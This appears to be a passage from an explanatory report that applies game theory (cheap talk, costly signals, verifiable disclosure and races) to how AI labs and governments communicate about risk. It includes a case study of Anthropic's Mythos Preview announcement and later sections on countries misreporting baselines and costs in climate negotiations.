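A speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public. Speaking to both in public can also keep a speaker honest who would not be honest with each in private. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that this effect, called mutual discipline, disappears if speakers can certify their statements.

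### Reputation

So far we have assumed that the lab speaks only once. If it expects to deal with the same regulator for years, it could lose the regulator's trust by lying. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds a good reputation, which can support a long relationship without a binding contract. But someone can also gain by building trust and then exploiting it.

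For example, suppose credibility is worth 3 a year to a lab, and each year of delay reduces the value of a future gain by a fifth. Its credibility from next year onwards is worth 12 today. If a lie were certain to be discovered and end all trust, the lab would lie for a gain of 20 but not for 10. A long record of accurate reports on small matters is therefore weaker evidence that the lab will be honest about the most important decision, when the gain from lying is greatest. A lab that expects to gain a decisive lead soon may also care less about what regulators will believe afterwards.

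Reputation also deters lying only if lies are discovered. If the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the lie, the expected loss falls to 6 and lying for a gain of 10 becomes worthwhile. A misstated probability of catastrophe may never be discovered, but claims about when a model will acquire a particular ability are easier to check later. A developer's record on those claims is some evidence of its general honesty, but a developer that forecasts capabilities accurately could still misstate the danger.

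### Why governments bluff

Governments bargaining over AI safety may find it even harder to believe each other. Suppose country A asks country B to pay part of the cost of an agreement. The agreement is worth 80 to B if B is privately worried about AI and 40 if it isn't, and B will pay up to that value. A gains whatever B pays, and both get nothing if the talks fail. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is worried. B would always accept a request for 40, but a request for 80 brings A 48 on average, so A asks for 80. The talks then fail 40 percent of the time, even though B would have paid 40.

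B could say that it is unworried, but a worried B would say the same to save 40. A therefore learns nothing from the statement and asks for 80 anyway. Fearon reaches a similar result for a state deciding how much territory to seize from another that may or may not fight back. If the threatened state loses nothing by making announcements, the aggressor makes the same demand whatever it hears, except in equilibria where it chooses among demands at random. In the regulator example, a lab with a more dangerous model wanted stricter rules, which gave it some reason to be honest. B has no such reason, because it wants a smaller bill whatever it believes.

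This may be why true warnings went unheeded in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor was also hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria, so Britain may not have seen until late in the crisis that it needed to warn Germany more firmly.

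Sometimes a state would like others to know the truth but cannot safely prove it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its forces were better than Russia thought. Explaining Japan's plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, a government that wanted to prove how dangerous its AI was might have to reveal capabilities that a rival could copy or prepare for.

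### Actions that are too expensive to fake

A costly signal is an action that a party with different beliefs would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose a lab gains 70 by convincing others that it is worried about risk, and a pause in training costs any lab 100 in lost revenue. A worried lab also values the reduction in danger at 50, so its net cost is only 50. It will pause and an unworried lab will not, so observers can infer from a pause that a lab is worried. If the pause cost only 60 in lost revenue, both labs would pause and observers would learn nothing from it.

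Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They list four types of costly signal, and AI developers could use versions of each:

- **Tying hands** means making a promise that would be expensive to break. A developer could sign a contract that imposes a large penalty if it trains a model beyond a stated limit.
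- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays now and cannot recover, such as the revenue a developer gives up by delaying a finished model.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time. A developer could bind itself to devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research for five years.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later by following through. A developer could build expensive secure facilities that would make strict rules cheaper to obey.

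Lobbying for a rule that would cost the developer more than its rivals could also be credible evidence of its concern, provided the lobbying makes the rule more likely to pass. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) includes agreeing to an independent audit as a possible signal, and recommends asking how easily a company could send a signal without behaving as the signal implies. An audit is easy to fake if the company chooses the auditor and controls what the auditor may publish. The six American companies agreed to hire auditors, but with no deadline for the audits, so their agreement is weak evidence of concern.

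Costly signals have their own problems. Rosenstock notes that an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success, so a worried developer with little money might be unable to send one. Patell and Guest warn that a penalty that looks large today could be trivial to a country made far richer by AI, and that new leaders may not share the intentions of those who made a commitment. Both of these concerns apply to companies too. A costly pause shows that a developer had a strong reason to stop, but observers still have to work out whether that reason was concern about risk or something else, such as fear of lawsuits or a training run that was going badly.

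### How people behave in experiments

In these models, people lie whenever they benefit from it, but real people seem to lie less often. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk achieved more of the available gains than is theoretically possible for self-interested bargainers with private information. They took this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

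In 2006 the economists Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested the model of an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. The sender saw one of five numbers and sent a message about it to the receiver, who then chose an action. The receiver did best by matching the number, while the sender wanted a somewhat higher action. Messages became less informative as the two players' interests diverged, as predicted. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than the model predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites several later studies that also found senders revealing too much, and others in which receivers trusted biased messages too much or discounted them too heavily.

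It is unclear how far this honesty extends to AI companies. An individual in an experiment may dislike lying, whereas lawyers and communications staff may check a company's statement before release. But employees who dislike lying may object to a false statement or expose it.

Talk can also help several parties act together. Dean's slides describe villagers who catch something only if all of them hunt, and the same reasoning applies to three labs considering a pause. Suppose each lab gains 1 if all three pause and nothing otherwise, and each privately knows how much it would lose by pausing, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.25. Without communication, the only equilibrium is for no lab to pause. Now suppose each lab first says yes or no, and they pause only if all say yes. Each says yes if it would lose less than 1, which happens 80 percent of the time, so the chance of a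 joint pause rises from zero to 51 percent. No lab gains by lying, because a pause by the other two alone is worth nothing to it. If a lab could get ahead while the others paused, it would have a reason to say yes and keep training.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, studied a game in which such free-riding is possible. Each of three players had an endowment whose value only that player knew. If at least two contributed their endowments, all three received a benefit, so a player could gain by letting the other two contribute. When the players chose simultaneously without talking, their behaviour strongly supported the theory's predictions. When each player could first send one of two messages, the results were mixed. Players responded strongly to the messages they received but sent messages less systematically. A listener who relies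 heavily on such messages could easily make mistakes.

In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledges to prevent a catastrophe. Players in groups of ten could contribute to a common effort, and everyone in the group lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. They first announced non-binding pledges, then decided how much to contribute. When players knew that the threshold was 150, groups usually reached it. When they knew only that it was somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and players contributed much less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how much money they would lose in a catastrophe reduced cooperation far less.

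Players who know the threshold have a strong reason to keep their pledges, because a small shortfall could cause the whole loss. If nobody knows where the threshold is, one player's contribution has only a small chance of making the difference, so free-riding is more tempting. Nobody knows how much caution would prevent an AI catastrophe, so voluntary pledges on AI safety are probably closer to the unknown-threshold case, in which cooperation collapsed.

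## What changes when evidence of danger can be checked?

A lab doesn't need its listeners' trust if it can prove what it says. Test logs, a working demonstration of an attack and an outside assessor's report all allow verifiable disclosure, in which the lab can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. The lab can still mislead people by staying silent, unless they know how to interpret its silence.

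### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that firms with information they can prove may reveal all of it, even if most of them would prefer not to. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five labs have measured how dangerous their models are, and the scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A regulator knows the five scores but not which lab has which, and every lab wants to look safe. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average of 30 for each. The labs with scores of 10 and 20 therefore publish. The average among the silent labs is now 40, so the lab with 30 publishes too, followed by the lab with 40. Only the lab with 50 stays silent, and the regulator can then work out its score.

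With cheap talk, a lab whose interests differed too much from the regulator's could convey no information to it. When evidence can be checked, this conflict of interest does no harm only if several conditions hold. One is that disclosures are truthful, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that antifraud law has to be strong enough to keep them so. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly meets this requirement.

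The regulator must also know that each lab has a score. Suppose instead that each lab has only a 50 percent chance of having run the test. Labs with scores of 40 and 50 can then stay silent, because the regulator can't distinguish them from labs that have nothing to report. The regulator's best guess about a silent lab's score is about 34, so both labs look safer than they are. A legal duty to run the test would stop labs from concealing their scores in this way.

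A harder problem is that danger is easier to prove than safety. A lab can prove that its model can break into a system by demonstrating a break-in, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Unravelling starts when the safest lab proves that it is safe, and that lab may have no conclusive evidence to publish.

Publishing also has drawbacks. Details of a software flaw help attackers until somebody fixes it, and evidence of a powerful model may interest competitors. The same result may alarm a regulator and please an investor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses why a firm that is unsure of its audience's preferences may choose to disclose nothing.

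### A warning that a rival can read

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that can prove a danger but would reveal something about its progress by doing so. Lab A privately learns whether its tests have produced proof of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced or less advanced, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. If it has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. Defenders respond to a warning, for example by patching vulnerable software. Lab B, a competitor, sees whether A has issued a warning and then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

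The warning confirms a danger, which makes rushing less attractive to B. But advanced labs find dangerous capabilities more often, so the warning also suggests that A is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. The table lists the quantities in the model with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of proven dangers found by advanced labs | 0.6 |
| *u* | How likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
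| *b* | A's benefit from warning, before any costs | 3 or 6 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning (all costs from 0 to *C* are equally likely) | 12 |
| *K_H* | A's loss if B speeds up and A is advanced | 4 |
| *K_L* | A's loss if B speeds up and A is less advanced | 2 |
| *x* | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | To be found |

The value of *u* depends on what B stands to gain and lose. For example, suppose catching up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise, and speeding up means a loss of 5 once the danger is confirmed. B would then need to be at least 50 percent sure that A was advanced for speeding up to be worthwhile.

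An advanced lab issues a warning if preparing it costs less than *b* − *K_H x*, so it reports a fraction (*b* − *K_H x*)/*C* of its findings. A less advanced lab has less of a lead to lose, so it reports a larger fraction, (*b* − *K_L x*)/*C*.

Suppose *b* is 3. If B never sped up, both kinds of lab would report a quarter of their findings. Advanced labs would issue 60 percent of the warnings, so B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, an advanced lab would lose 4 by warning and gain at most 3, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, and B would have no reason to chase it. In equilibrium B speeds up just often enough that a warning leaves it exactly *u* sure that A is advanced:

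*q*(*b* − *K_H x*) / [*q*(*b* − *K_H x*) + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *K_L x*)] = *u*

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *b* / *b*†, where *b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*)

This applies when *q* is greater than *u* and *b* is less than *b*†. If *q* is no greater than *u*, B never speeds up, and if *b* reaches *b*†, B always speeds up. With the values in the table, *b*† is 4 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = 8. The next table shows what happens when the benefit from warning doubles, perhaps because a government starts to reward warnings.

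| | *b* = 3 | *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs' findings that lead to a warning | 12.5% | 25% |
| Less advanced labs' findings that lead to a warning | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 37.5% | 75% |
| All findings after which B speeds up | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| B's belief that A is advanced, after a warning | 50% | 50% |

With a larger reward, both reporting rates double, and so does the chance that B speeds up after each warning, so B speeds up four times as often overall. B's belief after a warning does not change. The larger reward encourages more of the advanced labs to report, which would make warnings stronger evidence of progress, but B's speeding up more often deters just enough of them to cancel the effect. A government that judged its reward scheme by the number and accuracy of warnings would therefore think the scheme was working well and would not notice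 that the race had become faster.

In the model, labs can also have an innocent reason for silence. When *b* is 3, fear of its rival cuts the share of findings that an advanced lab reports from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, even if the lab doesn't want to escape regulation. Silence about a proven danger can still give the public a false impression, but it isn't good evidence that the lab is trying to shift safety burdens.

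If *b* is no greater than *K_L*, there is a second equilibrium in which no lab warns, because every lab expects B to treat any warning as a sure sign of progress. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile. A less advanced lab would gain from warning under a wider range of responses by B than a more advanced lab would, so B should suspect that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced lab.

### When a voluntary warning still makes people safer

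In Ding's numerical example, a warning cuts the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings then reduce the overall risk if B speeds up after fewer than 75 percent of them. With these figures, the example above gives an average reduction of 1.5 points per warning when *b* is 3. When *b* is 6, the added danger from B's pursuit cancels the benefit.

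If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident, its voluntary warnings must make an accident less likely on average. The lab pays to prepare the warning and may lose business to its rival, B, so it would warn only if the help to defenders outweighed the danger from B moving faster. This reasoning fails if the lab also gains something else from warning, such as a subsidy, publicity or legal protection. It also fails if the warning protects the lab's own customers while the faster race endangers other people whose losses the lab ignores.

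A modest reward can still help, because a lab that ignores other people's losses will warn too rarely. Suppose A would lose 50 in an accident. Reducing the risk by 3 percentage points is then worth 1.5 to A, and adding a reward of 1.5 raises *b* to 3, which gives the lowest accident risk in this example. A reward of 4.5 would instead raise *b* to 6 and eliminate the gain.

Forcing labs to publish every proven danger would be worse here. B would know that advanced labs were no longer withholding findings, so whenever A published one, B would put the chance that A was advanced at 60 percent and speed up. Each finding would add 1 point to the risk. If labs instead had to send the same findings to defenders in confidence, and defenders could use them just as well, each finding would reduce the risk by 3 points.

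A confidential channel can also help when reporting is voluntary. Suppose A can tell a smaller group of defenders without B's knowledge, which cuts the accident risk by only 1 point, and the reward stays at 4.5. A confidential report is then worth 5 to A, and a public warning is worth 6. An advanced lab will warn in public only if the extra 1 is at least as large as its expected loss from pursuit, 4*x*. B can therefore speed up after at most 25 percent of public warnings. If it did so more often, all the advanced labs would switch to the confidential channel, and B would have no advanced lab to chase after a public warning.

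Advanced labs now report 42 percent of their findings instead of 25 percent, and less advanced labs report 46 percent instead of 37.5 percent. The accident risk, averaged over all findings, reported or not, falls by 0.8 points instead of staying the same. B's belief after a public warning is still 50 percent. With these numbers, labs could also settle on using only the confidential channel. None of this works if the reports leak to B.

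### How far the assumptions hold

The least certain assumption is that news of a rival's progress makes a lab speed up. If A's lead were too large to close, the same news could persuade B to give up, and advanced labs would then be the most eager to warn. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour, but those findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised race, and the experiment studied private risk rather than a shared disaster.

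Ding also gives the example of OpenAI, which reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a lab can react quickly to signs of progress, but the rumour was not a safety warning and pursuing the problem did not obviously endanger anyone.

Other assumptions matter less. B's belief stays exactly constant only if all rivals need the same degree of confidence before they speed up. If they need different degrees, a larger reward makes B slightly more confident that A is advanced, but reporting and pursuit still rise together. They also rise together under many other distributions of reporting costs.

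The model leaves out direct news about capabilities. Its warning proves only that a danger exists, and B has to infer the rest. Real announcements often include test scores, and rivals can learn about progress from these even if they infer nothing from the warning itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7 that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me".

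OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview later that month. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he likened it to building a bomb, then selling a shelter for $100 million, but only to chosen customers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so Altman benefits if customers and officials discount Anthropic's warnings. He could be right about the marketing and the warning could still be true. But if Anthropic expected the announcement to attract customers, it had a reason to warn besides preventing an accident, so we could not infer from its willingness to warn that the warning made people safer.

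Partners could check Anthropic's claims by testing the model on their own software, but Neowin noted at the time that there was no independent way to verify them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The announcement was therefore close to verifiable disclosure for the partners, and closer to cheap talk for everyone else until more evidence came out.

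OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools on April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement. The expansion looks like a response, although OpenAI had been running the programme since February. Widening access for defenders is also different from rushing to build a stronger model. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. They also can't show how much OpenAI inferred from the warning and how much it learned from the test scores Anthropic published with it.

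Even the date when rivals learned about Mythos is uncertain. WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post by a company that sells access to AI models, mentions a leak in March. To identify pursuit by OpenAI, an investigator would need to compare its pre-leak plans for computing power and releases with what it did afterwards.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). The two-month wait could have given defenders time to prepare, but it could also have been part of a marketing campaign to build demand before a launch, so the release does little to settle Altman's charge.

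### Does it help if rivals can see each other's progress?

Earlier models of AI races cover what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can improve their chance of finishing first by dropping safety precautions. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. In one example, there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 2, safety ranges from 0 to 1, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities and 33 percent if each knows only its own. It rises to 42 percent if each knows both, because teams that know they are close cut safety to stay ahead.

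In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which changes the result. Public knowledge of capabilities is then more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a large gap in capabilities compete less.

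Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's false boast in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken such a risky course if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. An AI company that exaggerates its model's dangerous abilities to win stricter rules for its rivals could provoke those rivals in the same way.

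Openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any time and so can respond when they see a rival pull ahead. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once. Ding classes both Fudenberg and Koh's model and *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, as models that treat what rivals can observe as fixed. When a lab can choose what to reveal, disclosure rules also change which labs speak up. Regulators could therefore want labs' speed to be public, which helps rivals hold each other to a common pace, but want proof of a particular danger kept confidential until defenders have acted on it.

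## How have countries misreported costs and baselines in climate negotiations?

Governments have bargained since the early 1990s over who should cut greenhouse gas emissions, and outsiders can now compare many of their claims with what happened. A country's share of the burden depends partly on its baseline, the past or projected level of emissions from which negotiators measure a promised cut. The share also depends on the country's abatement cost, which is what it would pay to cut emissions by a given amount. Each country largely supplies both numbers itself and can gain by exaggerating either.

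### Why high baselines and high costs pay

Suppose a country privately expects to emit 110 million tonnes in 2030 if it does nothing, and promises to emit 20 percent less than it publicly projects. With an honest projection, its limit is 88 million tonnes and it must cut 22 million. If it projects 140 million instead, its limit is 112 million and it doesn't have to cut anything. Where countries can trade emission permits, it can also sell permits for the 2 million tonnes it doesn't need.

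A country that exaggerates its costs can shift cuts onto others and raise the total cost. Suppose countries A and B must cut 60 million tonnes between them, and cutting *q* million tonnes costs either country *q*²/2 million dollars, so each further tonne costs more than the last. They agree to divide the work so that the last tonne costs the same in both countries, which minimizes the total cost. If both report their costs honestly, each cuts 30 million tonnes and pays $450 million. If A claims its costs are twice as high as they are, it cuts 20 million tonnes and pays $200 million, while B cuts 40 million tonnes and pays $800 million. The total cost rises from $900 million to $1 billion because B makes cuts that A could have made for less.

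A country whose baseline or cost estimate turns out too high may have manipulated it, openly chosen the most favourable assumption the rules allowed, or made an honest mistake. Forecasters make such mistakes when an economy unexpectedly collapses or an invention makes cleaner production cheap.

### Surplus permits in Russia and Ukraine

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries a limit on their emissions for 2008–2012, usually relative to 1990, and allowed them to trade permits. Russia and Ukraine agreed not to exceed their 1990 levels. But their emissions had already fallen sharply when the Soviet economy collapsed, so they were likely to have permits left over. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because selling it would let the buyers emit more even though the sellers had made no deliberate cuts.

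*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated Russia and Ukraine's surplus of emission permits under six scenarios for the world's energy system. In the central scenario, the surplus was about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth between $22 billion and $170 billion depending on the permit price. In the scenario with fast growth and heavy coal use, the surplus almost disappeared.

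The actual surplus was larger than any of these estimates. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, put it at 5.8 billion tonnes for Russia and 2.6 billion for Ukraine. These figures cover all the greenhouse gases in the treaty, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, while the forecast covered only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But fossil fuels accounted for 79 percent of Russia's emissions in 1990, so this difference explains only part of the gap. Ukraine used 43 percent of its allowance of 4.6 billion tonnes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*.

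The size of the surplus looks like an honest error. Forecasters with nothing to gain made the same mistake, and Victor and colleagues found that earlier short-term scenarios had systematically underestimated the depth of the recession. Even *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010), published in the campaigners' newsletter ECO, attributed the surplus to a miscalculation of future emissions.

However, forecasting errors don't explain why there was a surplus at all. Anyone at Kyoto in 1997 could see that Russian and Ukrainian emissions were already far below 1990 levels, so the other parties accepted a baseline that clearly favoured both countries. The treaty similarly let Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania choose base years before 1990, when their emissions were 15 to 17 percent higher. This changed the combined target for Eastern Europe from 7 percent below 1990 emissions to 3.3 percent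 above them.

### Australia's land-clearing clause

In the closing hours of the Kyoto conference, Australia proposed a sentence about how to calculate the 1990 baseline, and delegates adopted it without objection. If changes in land use and forestry had released more greenhouse gas than they absorbed in a country in 1990, that country had to include emissions from land clearing in its baseline. In practice this helped only Australia, where farmers had been clearing land very quickly in 1990.

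The *Report of the review of the initial report of Australia* (2009), published by the UNFCCC, the UN body that administers the climate treaties, gives the final baseline as 547.7 million tonnes, including 131.5 million from deforestation. Australia's target was 108 percent of its baseline, so the clause raised its limit from about 449 million tonnes a year to 592 million. Land clearing in 2008–2012 counted against the higher limit, but there was much less of it by then. Australia met its target even though its emissions from everything except land use rose 27 percent between 1990 and 2005. It had 128 million tonnes of permits left over and later won permission to use them in the next period.

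Australia knew at Kyoto that its land-use emissions had already begun to fall. *Meeting National Emissions Reduction Obligations*, a 2019 case study of Australia, reports that by 1997 they were 66 million tonnes below their 1990 level. That drop more than offset the growth in emissions from electricity, transport and other energy use over the same period. Some of the later decline came from strict land-clearing laws in Queensland, so Australia did make some effort to meet its target.

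Australia also argued that its dependence on coal made cutting emissions costly. It said that even a target 8 percent above 1990 emissions would mean cutting 17 percent from business as usual, the level it expected without new policies. This implies business-as-usual emissions 30 percent above 1990, a reasonable forecast for emissions outside land use, which had risen 27 percent by 2005. But the target also covered land clearing, which was falling fast, so the claim made the target sound much harder to meet than it was.

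In its submission *Land-use change and Australia's Kyoto target* (1999), the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that other countries' negotiators hadn't understood what the Kyoto Protocol's land-use clause would do. The government replied that it had published the land-clearing figures and concealed nothing. Both claims could be true, and the clause is best described as a favourable assumption that other countries accepted without checking.

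The data left room for manipulation. Official estimates showed land clearing falling from 675,000 hectares in 1990 to 331,000 in 1991. The Australia Institute calculated that if the drop had come a year earlier, Australia's emissions limit would have been 6 percent lower, a difference worth perhaps $640 million in permits. Queensland's 1990 figure was an interim estimate of 475,000 hectares, for which the official inventory gave a possible range of 350,000 to 600,000. This does not show that officials altered the figures, and the estimates changed several times as better data arrived.

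### Business as usual in Paris pledges

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge. Turkey and Mexico both promised cuts relative to business as usual, which let them choose the baseline as well as the percentage. The table gives their main pledges in millions of tonnes, including emissions and absorption by land and forests. Mexico's figures cover only the cuts it promised regardless of foreign support.

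| Pledge | Baseline | Promised cut | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2015 (for 2030) | 1,175 | 21% | 929 |
| Turkey, 2023 (for 2030) | 1,175 | 41% | about 700 |
| Turkey, 2025 (for 2035) | 1,109 | 42% | 643 |
| Mexico, 2016 (for 2030) | about 973 | 22% | about 759 |
| Mexico, 2020 (for 2030) | 991 | 22% | 773 |
| Mexico, 2022 (for 2030) | 991 | 35% | 644 |

Turkey's first pledge, which sounded like a cut of a fifth, allowed emissions of up to 929 million tonnes in 2030. Its emissions in 2023 were only 483 million tonnes, according to Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026), an analysis by a research group that rates national pledges. They would have had to grow by nearly 10 percent a year from then on to exceed the limit, and by more than 13 percent a year to reach the baseline from which the cut was measured.

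In 2023 Turkey almost doubled the percentage cut it pledged but kept its 2015 baseline, although emissions had grown much more slowly than projected. Its 2025 pledge uses a slightly lower baseline, but the new limit is still 31 percent above 2023 emissions, according to the Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026). Climate Action Tracker expects existing policies to bring emissions to between 551 and 641 million tonnes in 2035, excluding land and forests. The pledge allows 694 million on the same basis, so Turkey could probably meet it without new policies.

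The Republic of Türkiye's *The Second Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)* (2025), however, calls the target both more ambitious and realistic, and says international finance will be essential to achieving it. If Climate Action Tracker's projection is right, Turkey is overstating its need for help as well as its baseline. The pledge doesn't explain how officials calculated the baseline, but says a later report will give details.

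Turkey's 2015 baseline could have been an honest forecast by a government that expected rapid growth. Keeping it eight years later is harder to excuse, because Turkey had its own emissions data by then, so it was at least a favourable assumption. An internal forecast well below the published one would be evidence of manipulation, but neither assessment cites one.

Mexico's case is smaller and more ambiguous. In 2020 it repeated its promise to cut emissions 22 percent below its baseline, or 36 percent with foreign support, but raised the baseline by almost 2 percent. This allowed it to emit about 14 million tonnes more. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* leaves out land and forests and puts the increase at 11 million tonnes, from 763 to 774 million. The limit with foreign support rose from 625 to 638 million. The group concluded that Mexico had broken the Paris Agreement's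 rule that each pledge must go further than the last.

A 2 percent revision is well within the range of honest error. Mexico lowered its projections for transport, power, and oil and gas, and raised them for farming, industry and waste, which doesn't look like an attempt to inflate every number. The revision's effect on Mexico's emissions limit also depends on how much forests contribute. Climate Action Tracker assumed that forests would absorb the same tonnage as in the earlier plan. If they contributed the same percentage of the cut as before, the limit outside land use would not have changed. But the new pledge omitted each sector's planned contribution, which the 2016 version had included, so outsiders couldn't tell which assumption was right.

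In 2022, Mexico promised a deeper cut, to 35 percent below the same baseline. A watchdog group still considered the new target worse than the previous one because of the higher baseline and selective accounting, according to Carbon Pulse's *Mexico’s updated Paris target backslides on already-meagre GHG reduction commitment* (2022).

Weak pledges matter more if countries can sell the emission allowances they don't use. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) estimated that easily met Paris pledges could generate between 18.7 and 28.3 billion tonnes of new "hot air" (surplus allowances that don't come from cutting emissions), more than the surplus from the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period.

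### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Some factories that make refrigerants also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that causes thousands of times more warming than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol's credit schemes gave factories one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they destroyed, and each credit let its buyer emit one more tonne.

Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while credits from developing countries sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. If destroying a tonne of this waste gas earned 10,000 credits at a profit of only €4 each, the factory would gain €40,000, so it would be profitable to make extra gas just to destroy it. The extra gas would never reach the atmosphere, but total emissions would still rise because buyers would use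 the credits to emit more.

Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) examined three large Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported that in 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their official documents and increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels.

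Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. A Russian carbon-market expert disputed the finding. But ordinary changes in demand are unlikely to explain why all three projects increased their waste at once, just as they dropped their safeguards. Of the climate cases, this is the closest to proven manipulation. The factories misrepresented how much gas there would have been without the credits, which didn't require a false measurement because they really were destroying the gas.

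Evidence from developing countries supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. A later study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some plants had increased production from 2001 to 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and so received too many credits. Other plants received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out overall, but the plants that had inflated their baselines kept the extra money.

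Surplus permits probably made the problem in Russia and Ukraine worse. A government that approved a credit had to give up one of its own permits, which should have made it careful, but these governments had billions to spare. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) studied the whole scheme under which industrialised countries could sell such credits, and judged that about three quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent cuts caused by the scheme. Using these credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

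### Why costs come in below forecast

In 1990 the United States created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. Forecasts at the time commonly put the price at several hundred dollars a ton, and some industry estimates exceeded $1,000. In early 1996 permits sold for about $70 a ton.

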